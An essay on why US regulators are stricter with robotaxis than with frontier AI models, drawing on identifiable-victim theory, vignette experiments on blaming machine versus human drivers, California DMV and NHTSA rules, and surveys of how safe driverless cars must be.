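# Identifiable Victims, Blame and the Strictness of Driverless Car Regulation Compared with Frontier AI

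## The question and three possible explanations

An automated vehicle is a vehicle driven by software. It is driverless if no human inside has to be ready to take over, and a driverless vehicle that carries paying passengers is a robotaxi. A frontier model is a general-purpose AI model at or near the most capable level of its time. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic build such models. Robotaxis have already been in crashes that injured people. With frontier models, many researchers and officials worry most about a frontier catastrophe, meaning mass death or comparable damage caused by or through such a model, but none has happened yet.

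American law treats the two dangers differently. A robotaxi company can lose its right to operate after one crash. On 24 October 2023 the California Department of Motor Vehicles (DMV) suspended the driverless permits of Cruise, a General Motors company, with immediate effect, according to its *DMV Statement on Cruise LLC Suspension* (2023). KQED's *California DMV Pumps the Brakes on Cruise Driverless Taxis in San Francisco* (2023) reports that a pedestrian had been seriously injured in a San Francisco collision three weeks earlier, and that the DMV also faulted Cruise for not disclosing the full details. The developer of a frontier model faces far fewer requirements before release. California's statute, for example, requires the largest developers to publish a plan for managing catastrophic risk and to report serious safety incidents, but they need no permit to release a model.

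Why would a society be stricter about a machine that has hurt a few people than about one that might kill a great many? One proposed psychological explanation is that people blame machines more than humans for the same harm, care more about a known victim than a probable one, and hear a great deal about each robotaxi crash. Other explanations don't rely on psychology, and the difference in strictness is less clear than the Cruise case suggests.

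### Victims, blame and salience

The distinction between known and probable victims comes from *The life you save may be your own*, an essay on public spending by the economist Thomas Schelling (1968). Schelling imagined a six-year-old girl with brown hair who needs thousands of dollars for an operation that will prolong her life until Christmas. Small donations would swamp the post office. He then imagined a report that, without a sales tax, the hospitals of Massachusetts will deteriorate and preventable deaths will rise by a barely perceptible amount. He thought few people would shed a tear or offer to pay.

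The girl is an identifiable victim, a particular person already known to be harmed or at risk, whether or not a name or picture is available. The future hospital patients are statistical victims, people whom we expect to be harmed, based on probabilities, but cannot yet identify. They are as real as the girl, since particular people will die in the worse hospitals.

Economists trace the term "value of a statistical life" to the same essay. Suppose 100,000 people would each pay $50 to lower their own risk of dying this year by 1 in 100,000. Together they would pay $5 million, and the expected number of deaths would fall by one. In general, if *N* people each pay *w* for a risk reduction of *p*, they pay *Nw* to prevent *Np* expected deaths, so a statistical life is worth *w/p* to them. A regulator who always applied this arithmetic would count an expected death the same whether or not anyone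 could name the person. The identifiable victim effect is the claimed tendency to do more for an identifiable victim than for statistical victims. Schelling did not dismiss this tendency as a mistake. He wrote that the death of a named individual involves "anxiety and sentiment, guilt and awe, responsibility and religion".

The standard real example of an identifiable victim is Jessica McClure, a child trapped in a well in Texas. People sent her family more than $700,000 for the rescue, money that could have saved hundreds of children if spent on preventive health care, as Small and Loewenstein point out in *Helping a Victim or Helping the Victim*. In *Murdering Statistical Lives*, Linnerooth contrasted the coal miner in a collapsed mine and the climber stranded in a blizzard with people who die of cancer or on the highway. Highway deaths were therefore an established example of statistical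 lives well before robotaxis existed. Someone killed or injured in a robotaxi crash becomes an identifiable victim rather than a statistical one.

Jessica McClure's donors hoped to help the girl herself, but a regulator who suspends a robotaxi permit does nothing for the pedestrian already in hospital. The suspension protects only statistical victims. Identifiable victims can therefore explain strict rules only if a known victim makes people more willing to protect strangers from the same danger. That is a further psychological claim that needs its own evidence.

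Blame asymmetry is the tendency to judge a harm more harshly when a machine caused it than when a human caused the same harm. Real crashes differ in many ways, including speed, visibility and injuries, so psychologists mostly study the asymmetry with vignette experiments, in which people judge short written cases that differ in one detail, such as who was driving. Shared control, in which software drives while a human must supervise and step in when needed, complicates the comparison because people can divide the blame between the two.

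Salience is how readily an event comes to mind, which depends on coverage and vividness as well as frequency. Tens of thousands of people die on American roads every year, and most of these deaths get no attention beyond the local news. A reader who can recall several robotaxi crashes and hardly any ordinary ones may conclude that robotaxis are more dangerous, even if their crash rate is lower. A video of a robotaxi doing something alarming can be salient even when there is no victim.

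### What US regulators demand of driverless cars

Strictness also has more than one part: how much safety a rule or regulator demands, how early it acts, and what it can take away. California and the federal government seem to differ greatly on these measures.

Under rules that California adopted on 28 April 2026, a company must test its autonomous vehicles with a safety driver, and then without one, before it can apply to deploy them commercially. Each testing stage requires at least 50,000 miles for light vehicles and 500,000 for heavy ones, according to the California DMV's *New Autonomous Vehicle Regulations Strengthen Oversight and Enforcement, Authorize Trucks and Transit* (2026). The company must also prepare a safety case, a structured argument with evidence that the hardware, software and operations are safe. It must also satisfy the DMV that its vehicles pose no unreasonable risk.

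A company can easily lose its permit. Under the California DMV's *Article 3.8. Deployment of Autonomous Vehicles*, the department normally gives 30 days' written notice before it suspends, revokes or restricts one. It can skip the notice if, for example, the company has misrepresented safety information, the driving system is subject to an open federal recall, or the department determines that the deployment poses an "imminent hazard". The company then has five days to request a hearing, which the DMV must provide within 21 days of the request, and the order stays in force in the meantime. Instead of suspending the permit, the department can impose milder restrictions, such as a smaller fleet, shorter hours, a ban from one type of road or a requirement to put a human back in the vehicle. Since July 2026 police officers have been able to issue a notice when a driverless car commits a traffic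 violation, and the company must pass it to the DMV within 72 hours. The article sets no number of crashes or injuries for an "imminent hazard", so officials have wide discretion, and a vivid case could sway how they use it.

The National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA), the federal agency for vehicle safety, acts mostly after the fact. Its 2021 *Standing General Order on Crash Reporting* requires named manufacturers and operators to report a crash if an automated driving system was in use within 30 seconds of it and the crash had certain results, including a death, a trip to hospital, an air bag deployment, a tow, a collision with a pedestrian or other vulnerable road user, or property damage above a threshold. Companies must report the most severe crashes within five days and the others monthly. For driver-assistance systems that a human must supervise, a tow or property damage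 alone does not make a crash reportable.

NHTSA lightened the order in 2025 by adding the damage threshold and no longer requiring a monthly report from companies with nothing to report. The order also does not require companies to tell NHTSA how far their vehicles travel. This bears on salience, because the published files therefore contain a long list of robotaxi crashes but no crash rate. California does collect mileage every quarter.

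If the reports point to a safety defect, NHTSA can investigate, which may lead to a recall. Waymo, the Alphabet company that leads the American robotaxi business, recalled thousands of vehicles in 2026 after its cars drove through construction zones at speed, as Claims Journal's *US Takes Aim at Autonomous Car Mishaps in Safety Rulemaking Push* (2026) recounts. NHTSA has held the same power over ordinary carmakers for decades and also uses it for faulty brakes and air bags, so a federal investigation of a robotaxi company does not by itself show that regulators are harsher on machines.

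The federal government does not require vehicles to be approved before sale. Manufacturers themselves certify that a vehicle meets the federal safety standards, and NHTSA checks compliance once it is on the market. Jonathan Morrison, the head of NHTSA, has called this an American advantage over countries with premarket approval, according to Autonomy Global's *Driving Autonomy, Defending Stability*. No federal standard yet measures how well the software drives. Morrison told Bloomberg in July 2026 that NHTSA wanted to set such "behavioral competencies" before President Trump's term ends, starting with a request for public comment, Claims Journal reported. The Department of Transportation's national strategy, released in September, also promises the first competency standards, but it is guidance and creates no new binding obligations (Fischer 2026, *The Road Ahead for Driverless Vehicles*).

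An exception applies to vehicles that depart from the existing standards, many of which assume a human driver. Amazon's Zoox, whose cars have no steering wheel, needed federal permission to charge for rides. It received permission in July 2026 for up to 2,500 vehicles over two years but still needed state and local approval, according to ABC News' *Some robotaxis approved to operate without steering wheels* (2026). Tesla's Cybercab has no steering wheel, pedals or outside mirrors either, but Tesla certified the car itself instead of applying for an exemption. NHTSA opened an inquiry in September 2026, the same week Tesla began carrying passengers in the car in Austin. Tesla then opened service in Dallas in November and scheduled Miami for December, the Chinese technology site IT之家 reported in *美国无方向盘无踏板自动驾驶车辆联邦法规即将落地* (2026). NHTSA is rewriting six of its standards to accommodate vehicles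 without manual controls.

States and cities fill the gaps in federal law unevenly. In Washington, DC, an automated vehicle still could not operate without a driver in mid-2026, according to the Eno Center for Transportation's *Autonomous Vehicles Regulatory Landscape Update* (2026).

The premise that driverless cars face strict rules therefore holds for California and for how fast regulators can act after something goes wrong. It is weak for federal law before sale, where carmakers largely certify their own compliance and the current administration is removing old requirements faster than it writes new ones. Any explanation has to account for this mix of strict and loose regulation.

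### Three explanations and their predictions

According to the psychological explanation, regulation is stricter when the victims are known and a machine caused the harm, whatever the size of the risk. If this is right, we would expect a severe response when a robotaxi injures one person, even if the fleet is safer than human drivers. We would also expect rules on frontier AI to stay loose even when experts rate the danger of catastrophe high, because a possible catastrophe has no identifiable victims.

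Under the principled explanation, strictness depends on the evidence about future harm and on whether anyone can prevent it. One driverless car crash can be strong evidence, because the cars in a fleet run much the same software and a fault in one is probably a fault in all, whereas one human driver's carelessness is little evidence about other drivers. Regulators also know that they can deal with a faulty robotaxi by taking it off the road until the company fixes it. With frontier models, both the size of the danger and the remedy are in dispute, and a careful regulator might demand less for that reason alone.

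The institutional explanation is based on existing legal powers. The DMV could stop Cruise in a day because it already had a permit system, and NHTSA could investigate because Congress had given it authority over vehicle defects in the 1960s. An official who became convinced that a frontier model was dangerous might have no permit to suspend, and would then have to wait for a legislature to act.

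| Situation | Psychological | Principled | Institutional |
|---|---|---|---|
| One known victim, good overall safety record | Severe response | Severe only if the crash reveals a fault likely to recur | Severe where a regulator already holds a permit or recall power |
| Repeated failures that hurt nobody | Mild response | Severe if the failures predict injuries | Severe if existing powers reach them |
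| Named victims of an AI product that no agency licenses | Quick and strict new demands | Depends on proof of cause and on a workable fix | Slow response, through courts and new statutes |
| Very large possible harm, no victims yet | Loose rules | Rules in proportion to the evidence | Loose rules until a legislature creates powers |

An ordinary robotaxi crash can't show which of these explanations is right, because it combines a victim, a news story, evidence of a fault and an agency with the power to act. Episodes in which only some of these are present are informative, such as failures without injuries, or deaths that people attribute to a product no agency licenses. The test for each episode is how the actual response compares with the response each of the three explanations would have predicted.

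More than one explanation can be true of the same event. Public anger over a known victim may lead a legislature to create a power that officials later use dispassionately, based on evidence. Each explanation is more useful if it rules out some outcomes, but all three can be stretched to fit apparent counterexamples. If an incident without a victim draws a strict response, a defender of the psychological account can say the incident was salient. A defender of the principled account can nearly always find some evidence of future harm.

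California's order against Waymo in November 2026 is one example. On 5 November, three Waymo cars entered an active construction closure on Highway 101 near Burlingame. In a separate incident, a Waymo tried to get around Highway Patrol cars that were slowing traffic in San Francisco. *Waymo says its robotaxis crash far less than humans* (Sataua, 2026) reports that on 11 November the DMV declared the company's driverless freeway operations an imminent hazard and barred them, although Waymo said that nobody had been hurt and nothing had been hit. The company also reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes than comparable human drivers over more than 270 million miles. Bryan Reimer of MIT cautioned in an interview with Sataua that the software has changed constantly over those miles.

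An explanation based on victims alone would not have predicted this order, which counts against the idea that strictness requires a victim. Salience might have predicted it, because footage of the car and the Highway Patrol spread widely on social media, as Paoletto (2026) noted in *California bans Waymo on freeways amid "imminent hazard" warning*. But the DMV's stated reason was that the cars kept entering construction zones after an earlier restriction in May and the corrective actions that followed it. That recurring fault is evidence about future harm, and the DMV matched its remedy to the fault by letting Waymo continue to drive on surface streets. The rules adopted in April had also expressly authorized the DMV to impose this kind of partial restriction. The order therefore cannot separate the principled explanation from the institutional one, because either the recurring fault or the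 DMV's authority to respond to it could explain the decision.

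## Experiments that compare blame for machine drivers and human drivers

The psychological explanation depends on the blame asymmetry, which psychologists look for with vignette experiments. A researcher writes two versions of a crash with the same road, mistake and victim, but a person is driving in one and software in the other. Each participant reads one version, assigned at random, and rates how much the driver is to blame, often on a scale from 0 to 100. Because the assignment is random, a difference in average ratings too large to be chance must come from the change of driver.

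Studies use different scales, so psychologists often convert the gap into a standard unit, Cohen's *d*:

*d* = (average rating of the machine − average rating of the human) / standard deviation of the ratings

By convention, a *d* of 0.2 is small, 0.5 is medium and 0.8 is large. If one participant is picked at random from each group, the one who read about the machine gives the higher rating 50% of the time when *d* is 0, about 58% of the time when it is 0.27, and about 66% of the time when it is 0.59.

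### Crashes with one driver to judge

Peng Liu of Tianjin University and Du named the effect "blame attribution asymmetry". Their Chinese participants read a simulated news report about a car under shared control that had killed a pedestrian. Either the software or the person had caused the crash. *Road Rage Against the Machine* (Chu, Liu and colleagues, 2026) reanalysed one of these experiments, which had 325 participants. Average blame was 7.92 out of 10 for the software and its manufacturer and 7.42 for the human driver (*d* = 0.27). The gap was a little larger for how much participants thought each had caused the death (*d* = 0.36) and for the negative feelings they reported (*d* = 0.42).

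Participants also judged the machine's crash to be more severe and less acceptable, even though the harm was the same, and thought the victim should get more compensation, according to the Society for Risk Analysis' *People blame a vehicle's automated system more than its driver*. They did so whether the crash injured or killed someone. Professional judges showed a similar tendency with identical injuries in an experiment by Rachlinski and Wistrich (2022).

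However, the two versions of Liu and Du's crash differed in more than the driver. Zhang, Wallbridge and colleagues (2023) point out in *Public perception of autonomous vehicle capability determines judgment of blame and trust* that the software had a "malfunction", while the human was guilty of "inattentiveness". The blame question also covered the software and its manufacturer together in one version and a single person in the other. Some participants may simply have been more willing to give a company a high blame rating.

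Chu and colleagues avoided the difference in wording by showing 259 people in China a new crash scenario. A supermarket's vehicle, either fully automated or driven by a person, swerves on a cold and windy day after another vehicle suddenly changes lane. It loses control and kills a pedestrian on the sidewalk. Average blame was 6.73 for the machine and 5.24 for the human, a *d* of 0.59. The gap was about twice as large in this crash, which somebody else had set off, although this question too combined the machine with its manufacturer. César Hidalgo and colleagues reported a similar result from the United States in 2021, using accidents in which a tree fell or a pedestrian or dog ran into the road. Their participants judged the driverless car's action more harmful, less morally right and more intentional than the human's.

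*Blaming automated vehicles in difficult situations* (Franklin, Awad and Lagnado, 2021) tested whether people make allowances for what each kind of driver finds hard. It compared simple situations, complex ones that demand more skill, and novel ones that a driver has probably never met, such as a stationary vehicle that one can only pass by illegally crossing the center line. Software reacts quickly but copes badly with novelty, so the researchers expected people to excuse it in novel situations. In a first study with 198 participants, people blamed machines more than humans in both simple and complex situations. In a second with 317, they blamed machines more in novel and complex situations, while the result for simple ones was inconclusive. Difficulty had a large effect on blame for both kinds of driver. In the second study, average blame per story fell from about 73 out of 100 in simple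 situations to 61 in novel ones and 47 in complex ones. The researchers concede that the gap in blame between humans and machines looks small on such a scale.

Zhang and colleagues, at Cardiff University, gave 206 British participants six driving scenarios, each with three endings: a near-miss, a collision without injuries, and a collision with injuries. Half the participants read that an experienced driver with an impeccable safety record was driving, and the other half that an advanced computer system with an equally good record was. Participants blamed the computer more in five of the six scenarios. They blamed the human more in the sixth, in which pedestrians who had just left a bus stepped into the road from in front of it.

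People blamed the computer more than the human driver after both kinds of collision, but not after a near-miss. In a follow-up experiment, they tended to blame the human driver more after a near-miss. The extra blame for machines therefore required some tangible damage, but not an injury. The results of Zhang and colleagues would not have predicted California's freeway order against Waymo, since by Waymo's account its cars had hit nothing.

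*Humans, machines, and double standards?* (Mayer, Buchner and Bell, 2023) reports experiments on moral dilemmas rather than mistakes. A vehicle could neither brake nor swerve in time, so it had to hit either an obstacle, killing the person inside, or the one, two or five pedestrians on the road. Participants rated the choice from 1 (very reprehensible) to 6 (very justifiable). Among 360 participants, the average was 3.64 when a human made the choice and 3.18 when the vehicle did. Participants rated the human's choice as more justifiable whichever choice was made and however many people died.

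Mayer and colleagues then repeated the experiment with 755 people and added a third version, in which an intelligent driving system called "Alina" controlled the car. After the introduction, the text referred to the car only by that name. The averages were 3.39 for the human, 3.11 for Alina and 2.86 for the unnamed vehicle, so naming the system and calling it intelligent closed almost half the gap between the human and the unnamed vehicle. The software made the same choices with or without the name, so at least part of the asymmetry does not depend on what the machine did.

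### What happens when people learn more

In the largest of these experiments, the gap in blame between self-driving cars and human drivers closed as participants learned more about the crash. Stojilović, Franklin and colleagues (2024), in *Are autonomous vehicles blamed differently?*, asked 2,647 people to act as investigators. Either a taxi with a human driver or a self-driving car had collided with another car at a busy intersection and injured the person in it. When participants knew little more than that, they gave the self-driving car 64.0 points of blame out of 100 and the taxi driver 59.8, a small difference (*d* = 0.16).

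Participants then received five pieces of evidence, one at a time: whether the driver hit the other car on purpose, wanted a crash, could have foreseen it, was good at driving, and tried to prevent it. Each answer varied at random. Average blame rose from 61.9 to 72.9, but the difference between human and machine drivers disappeared. If that holds outside the laboratory, the difference should be larger in the first reports of a crash than after an investigator has established what happened. Regulators who act within days would then be more exposed to it than those who wait for a full inquiry.

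The gap did not close for the companies behind the vehicles. Participants gave the self-driving car's company 68.4 points and the human driver's taxi company 34.8, a *d* of 1.05. They gave the self-driving car's programmer 70.9 points and the taxi driver's instructor 21.1. They also blamed the injured victim slightly more when the other vehicle was self-driving. The company rating is probably more relevant to regulation, since companies hold the permits. But it is weak evidence of bias, because a self-driving car company has more control over how its car drives than a taxi firm has over how its employee drives.

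People may also blame governments. *Acceptance and Responsibility Attribution Toward Autonomous Ambulances Across Driving Conditions* (2026) cites an earlier study in which participants held both manufacturers and the government more responsible when an autonomous vehicle caused the crash. An official who expects to share the blame for a robotaxi crash has a reason to be strict that doesn't apply to ordinary crashes. But *Blaming the Machine, Billing the Victim?* (2026) reviews research on publicized AI failures in which participants saw more wrongdoing by the AI system but not by the organization, programmers or users behind it.

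### When a human shares control

The results are very different if a human is supposed to be supervising. Awad and Levine, with six colleagues, ran five studies for *Drivers are blamed more than their automated cars when both make mistakes* (2020). Their cars had a primary driver, who did the driving, and a secondary driver, who was supposed to step in if the primary driver made a mistake. Either could be human or machine. Each crash killed a pedestrian, in one of two ways:

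- In a bad intervention, the primary driver was on a safe course and the secondary driver wrongly steered into the pedestrian. Only one driver made a mistake.
- In a missed intervention, the primary driver was heading for the pedestrian and the secondary driver failed to swerve. Both made a mistake.

After a bad intervention, people blamed whoever had made the mistake. Among 786 American participants, a mistake raised a driver's rating for blame and causing the death by about 64 points out of 100, and whether the driver was human or machine made no reliable difference. An earlier version of the paper, *Blaming humans in autonomous vehicle accidents* (Awad, Levine and colleagues, 2018), compares humans and machines directly. Averaged across the driver at fault and the other driver, the rating was 53.4 for humans and 49.8 for machines, a difference that could be due to chance. A mistake also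 raised the rating by about the same amount for machines and humans.

After a missed intervention, people blamed the human about 17 points more than the machine, mainly because they blamed the machine less when a human was involved. When the software failed to swerve and the pedestrian was killed, it received 75.6 points of blame if it was driving alone, 59.5 if a human was supervising it, and 48.5 if it was the backup for a human driver.

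The reversal appeared again when participants read realistic news articles, and again in a sample of 2,000 people matched to the American population. The effect was about 11 points out of 100 in the first group of news readers but under 3 in the national sample. Awad and Levine emphasize that the direction was the same in 33 of 40 demographic subgroups, but a 3-point difference would hardly drive public policy by itself.

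People also blame human supervisors who had little chance of preventing the crash. In *Drivers of partially automated vehicles are blamed for crashes*, Beckers, Cavalcante Siebert and colleagues (2022) told 250 participants about a car that drove itself well for a long time and then suddenly asked its driver to take over. The driver failed to, and the car crashed. In some versions the driver had been paying full attention, while in others they had been looking for a podcast, reading the news, thinking about dinner or daydreaming about a holiday.

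Participants understood that a distracted driver was less aware of the road and less able to take over. They still put most of the responsibility on the driver and did not shift any of it to the car or the manufacturer as the driver's ability fell. They also did not blame a driver whose mind had wandered any less than one who had chosen to look for a podcast. Beckers and colleagues consider this unreasonable, because long periods of supervision are known to reduce attention. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish calls the human in this position a "moral crumple zone", because the person absorbs the blame for the system's failure as the front of a car absorbs the force of a collision.

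Other work fits this pattern. In *Intelligence brings responsibility*, participants held an active AI driving assistant much less responsible for a crash than the human driver (*d* = 1.19). McManus, Mesick and Rutchick found that people blamed human drivers more than they blamed users of autonomous vehicles. As the human became less involved in the harm, blame moved to the manufacturer and the technology company's executives.

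Based on their findings, Liu and his colleagues warned regulators that the public may overreact to crashes of automated cars. Awad and Levine's findings led them to worry instead that the public may underreact when a human shares control, so juries would let manufacturers off too lightly. They suggested federal safety rules to make up for this.

### Where the gap appears, closes and reverses

The table below puts the average ratings on a common scale from 0 to 100. A positive number means participants judged the machine more harshly than the human. The figures for Mayer and colleagues are ratings of how justifiable a choice was, and some of those for Awad and Levine combine ratings of blame with ratings of causing the death, so small differences between rows mean little.

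| Study | Situation | Gap in points |
|---|---|---|
| Chu and colleagues, from Liu and Du's data | One driver causes the crash | +6 |
| Chu and colleagues, new crash | Another vehicle forces the driver to swerve | +17 |
| Mayer and colleagues, two experiments | Unavoidable choice of who dies | +9 and +11 |
| Mayer and colleagues | The same, with a car named Alina | +6 |
| Stojilović and colleagues | Few details known | +4 |
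| Stojilović and colleagues | Five further facts known | About 0 |
| Awad and Levine | Only one of two drivers errs | −2, not reliable |
| Awad and Levine, three online samples | Human and machine both err | −17, −17 and −11 |
| Awad and Levine, national sample | Human and machine both err | −3 |

People tend to blame a machine driver more than a human one when something was hit and the machine was the only driver or the only one at fault, especially if the danger was sudden or the facts were sparse. They blame the two about equally after near-misses and when they know more about what happened. They blame the human more when both the machine and its human supervisor failed, or when a human driver should have seen the danger coming.

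Some findings don't fit even this description. In both Awad and Levine's bad interventions and Liu and Du's crashes, a single party was at fault in a car with shared control, but only Liu and Du found a gap in blame. The difference may come from the studies' wording, or from asking about the manufacturer in the same question. *Who's to Blame?* (Meier, Wylie and Laham, 2025) reports three studies in which blame depended on whether an agent had broken a norm, not on whether it was human or machine.

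A meta-analysis by Zhou (2025) combined 468 effect sizes from 146 studies that compared how people treat artificial agents and other humans, and found that people attribute less responsibility to the agents. A recent review, *How AI Reshapes Human Morality*, instead concludes that people tend to blame AI more when it causes harm. These findings may be compatible, because Zhou's studies are about people who interact with an agent themselves, whereas someone who reads about a robotaxi crash is an onlooker.

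The asymmetry should be strongest for robotaxis, because they have no human supervisor to take the blame. With driver-assistance systems, it should work in the manufacturer's favor. Federal crash reporting requirements are lighter for driver assistance, as the psychological explanation would predict, but a regulator who thought human supervision made these systems safer could have written the same rule. Many accidents with frontier models would also involve a person who gave the instructions or was supposed to check the output. If people judge these accidents as they judge crashes under shared control, they may blame the model and its developer less.

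### Why people might blame machines more

Liu and Du propose that people blame a machine more because a crash it causes makes them feel worse. Their participants did report more negative feelings about the machine's crash. In the new experiment by Chu and colleagues, however, negative feelings were nearly the same for the machine (7.38) and the human (7.43), and the gap in blame was larger than before. The asymmetry can therefore exist without a difference in negative feelings, though emotion may add to it in some cases.

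Disappointment at computers that people expected to drive very well doesn't seem to explain the reversal. Franklin and colleagues' participants said they had expected mistakes slightly more from machines than from humans. Awad and colleagues found that people rated the human and the machine as equally competent in shared control, so beliefs about competence can't explain the reversal either. Franklin and colleagues left open the possibility that people hold machines to a higher standard whatever they expect of them. For example, a passenger can doubt that software drives better than a person but still insist that it must before it is allowed on the road.

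Zhang and colleagues proposed a more specific version, in which people judge each kind of driver by what it ought to be good at. People expect computers to react quickly, so they blame a computer more for a sudden accident. They expect humans to read a situation, since an experienced driver knows that a stopped bus means pedestrians.

To test this, Zhang and colleagues gave 200 new participants scenarios with strong or weak warning signs. For example, a pedestrian about to step out was facing the road or facing away from it, and two people at the curb were quarrelling fiercely or chatting pleasantly. As predicted, participants blamed the machine more when the warning signs were weak and the human more when they were strong. The effect was small and only just statistically significant (*p* = 0.032), but warning signs are still the best available explanation of the bus scenario. General dislike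 of the technology explains less, since in the first Cardiff experiment participants' prior attitudes to autonomous vehicles hardly correlated with how much they blamed the vehicles.

The capability explanation is closely related to research on imagined alternatives. People assign more blame when they can easily imagine someone acting differently and getting a better outcome. It is easy to picture a computer braking in time for a child who runs out, or a driver slowing down behind a bus. This could also explain why participants in the study by Beckers and colleagues blamed distracted supervisors so heavily, since one can always imagine them watching the road. In the experiment by Stojilović and colleagues, both human and machine drivers got less blame if they had tried to prevent the crash. None of these researchers asked participants which alternatives they had in mind, so this interpretation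 is plausible but has not been tested directly.

Hidalgo has argued that people judge humans by their intentions and machines by their outcomes. If so, evidence of intent should change the blame for a human more than for a machine. As this predicts, Stojilović and colleagues found that crashing on purpose added about 12 points to the human's blame and about 6 to the machine's, although they call the difference negligible. The claim also implies that the number of deaths should matter more for a machine. The Cardiff result is consistent with this, since the machine got extra blame only after a collision. Yet in the larger Düsseldorf experiment, going from one pedestrian to five changed the ratings by about the same amount for humans and machines. Hidalgo's own crash scenarios also fit the claim poorly, because people rated the driverless car's action as more intentional than the human's, which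 would be odd if they ignored a machine's intentions.

Alina's success suggests that it matters whether people see the machine as something like a person. Lima, Grgić-Hlača and Cha (2023), in *Blaming Humans and Machines*, reached a related conclusion from three studies with 1,153 participants about AI systems that make consequential decisions. The unfairness or harmfulness of a decision clearly affected how much participants blamed the designers and users, but had little or no effect on how much they blamed the AI system. Blame for the system depended mostly on whether participants thought blaming a machine made sense. Lima and colleagues also note earlier research in which people reacted less strongly to discrimination by an algorithm than by a person. Findings about cars may therefore be a poor guide to other harms from AI.

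Harsher judgments of machines could also be rational. Chu and colleagues suggest that they could express reasonable doubt about an unfamiliar technology, a fair demand for higher standards from machines, or useful pressure on companies to improve. The vignettes hold the harm constant, but a machine's error may imply more future harm because a whole fleet may share the fault. A participant who realized this might judge the machine more harshly without any prejudice against machines. An experimenter could separate this reasoning from prejudice by telling some participants that the faulty software ran in only one car, or that the company had already fixed it, but none of the experiments above did so.

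### Language models as judges

In 2023, Chu and colleagues also asked OpenAI's GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 about the crashes, treating each new chat as a separate participant. On Liu and Du's crash, GPT-4 gave the machine and its manufacturer 9.01 points of blame and the human driver 8.30, while GPT-3.5 showed no reliable difference. On the new crash, which was unlikely to have been in the training data, both models gave the machine more blame. GPT-4's gap was 2.92 points, about twice that of the human participants. Its *d* was as high as 3.05 only because the model gives very similar answers every time, which makes the standard deviation small.

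In most of Hidalgo's scenarios, the models rated the driverless car's action as less intentional than the human's, often with the explanation that a car has no intentions, whereas Americans had rated the car's action as more intentional. Chu and colleagues infer from this that models and people may reach similar judgements of blame in different ways. GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 disagreed with each other and are both now long out of date, so the results may not hold for the models of 2026.

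### How far hypothetical crashes can be trusted

Everyone in these experiments knew that no one had been hurt. Awad and Levine point out that earlier research is divided on whether people respond to invented cases as they do to real ones. The clearest differences are in what people would do themselves, and less in how they judge others, which is somewhat reassuring for studies of blame. Awad and Levine also saw a parallel in two real crashes, of a Tesla in 2016 and an Uber test car in Tempe in 2018, where both the software and the human failed and the press focused on the human. The Uber crash happened after the first three of their five studies, so they could not have designed those studies around the reaction to it. But two crashes are only anecdotes, and the press may have had good reasons to focus on the human.

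People who hear about a real crash also see photographs, commentary and the opinions of others. Franklin and colleagues expect this to increase the asymmetry. If slightly more journalists blame the machine, many readers will see articles that do so, and if people adopt the majority view of those around them, a small initial difference could grow. Franklin and colleagues based this argument on models of social influence and did not test it. News coverage could also reduce the asymmetry, since it supplies details, and details closed the gap for Stojilović and colleagues. An analysis of social media comments, cited in the paper on autonomous ambulances, found that people blamed automated systems, human drivers and the publicity for the vehicles. This shows that the public does blame machines for real crashes, but not whether it blames them more than it would blame a human for the same crash.

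The ratings are hard to interpret. Most participants saw only one kind of driver, so they did not have to decide whether a machine deserved more blame than a human, and a 7 for software may not mean the same as a 7 for a person. Awad and Levine note that we can blame a forest fire for driving people from their homes without wanting to punish the fire. If participants blamed the car in that sense, a high rating does not necessarily mean they wanted penalties.

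Nearly all of this evidence is about cars, but the comparison with frontier AI requires evidence about other kinds of harm. *Human Attribution of Causality to AI Across Agency, Misuse, and Misalignment* (Carro and Lagnado, 2026) begins to extend the method to chains of events in which a person misuses an AI system or the system pursues the wrong goal. Its participants still judge a harm that has already happened in the story, so experiments of this kind can't measure how people respond to a catastrophe that has not occurred, when there is nobody to blame yet.

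## From blame to strict demands: surveys, judges and juries

Blaming machines more than people leads to stricter rules only if the public also demands more safety from machines, or if the people who apply the law treat machines more harshly. Surveys have measured the public's demands. The main evidence on how the law is applied is an experiment with 967 trial judges and a jury's verdict against Tesla.

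### How much safer people want driverless cars to be

Before Peng Liu named the blame asymmetry, he studied how much risk people would accept from self-driving cars. Liu, Yang and Xu surveyed 499 people in China for *How Safe Is Safe Enough for Self‐Driving Vehicles?* (2019). One group judged the risks of ordinary traffic, and the other judged the same risks in a future where self-driving cars did the daily driving, so nobody was asked to compare a self-driving car with a human driver. For each risk, such as one traffic death a year for every 10,000 people, participants chose between "never accept", "hard to accept", "easy to accept" and "fully accept".

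The researchers counted "easy" and "fully" as acceptance. Fewer people accept a risk as deaths become more frequent, and a logarithmic curve fits the answers closely:

*A* = *a* − *b* log *f*

Here *A* is the share of participants who accept the risk, *f* is the frequency of deaths, and the constants *a* and *b* differ between the two kinds of driving. One can solve each curve for *f* at a chosen value of *A* and see how much lower that frequency is for self-driving cars.

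*Self-Driving Vehicles against Human Drivers*, by Liu, Wang and Vincent, reports that half the Chinese participants would accept about 2.1 deaths a year per million people from human drivers, but only 0.5 from self-driving cars. Across acceptance levels from 30% to 80%, the accepted death rate for human drivers was on average 4.7 times the rate for self-driving cars. This is the source of the often repeated claim that people want self-driving cars to be "four to five times as safe". When the researchers repeated the survey with 549 people in South Korea, the ratio for deaths was 5.5. The ratios were lower for injuries (4.0 in Korea and 2.4 in China) and for property damage (3.5 in both).

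The absolute numbers are much harder to take seriously as demands. China's actual death rate was about 188 per million, according to the World Health Organization estimate that Liu and colleagues use. That is 376 times what half the participants would accept from self-driving cars, but also about 90 times what half would accept from human drivers. People evidently put up with far more risk than they call acceptable, because they need to get around. The ratio between the two acceptable rates is more informative, but it comes from comparing two groups, and nobody in the survey asked for a car four times as safe.

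A car that is "four to five times as safe" as a human driver has 75% to 80% fewer crashes. Waymo reports 82% fewer injury-causing crashes, which would make its cars about 5.6 times as safe. By that figure, its fleet would already meet the demand people make in surveys, at least for injuries, but California still barred it from freeways. So the DMV wasn't simply requiring robotaxis to beat human drivers by the margin given in surveys.

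Shariff, Bonnefon and Rahwan (2021), in *How safe is safe enough?*, asked a national sample of Americans how safe a ride-sharing car would have to be, compared with the average driver, before they would ride in it. Half of the 1,745 people in the analysis were asked about a self-driving car, and the rest about a car with a human driver whose company published safety data. Only 11% were willing to ride in a self-driving car that was 10% safer than the average driver. People also demanded more safety from the software than from the human driver, most clearly at the strict end of the scale.

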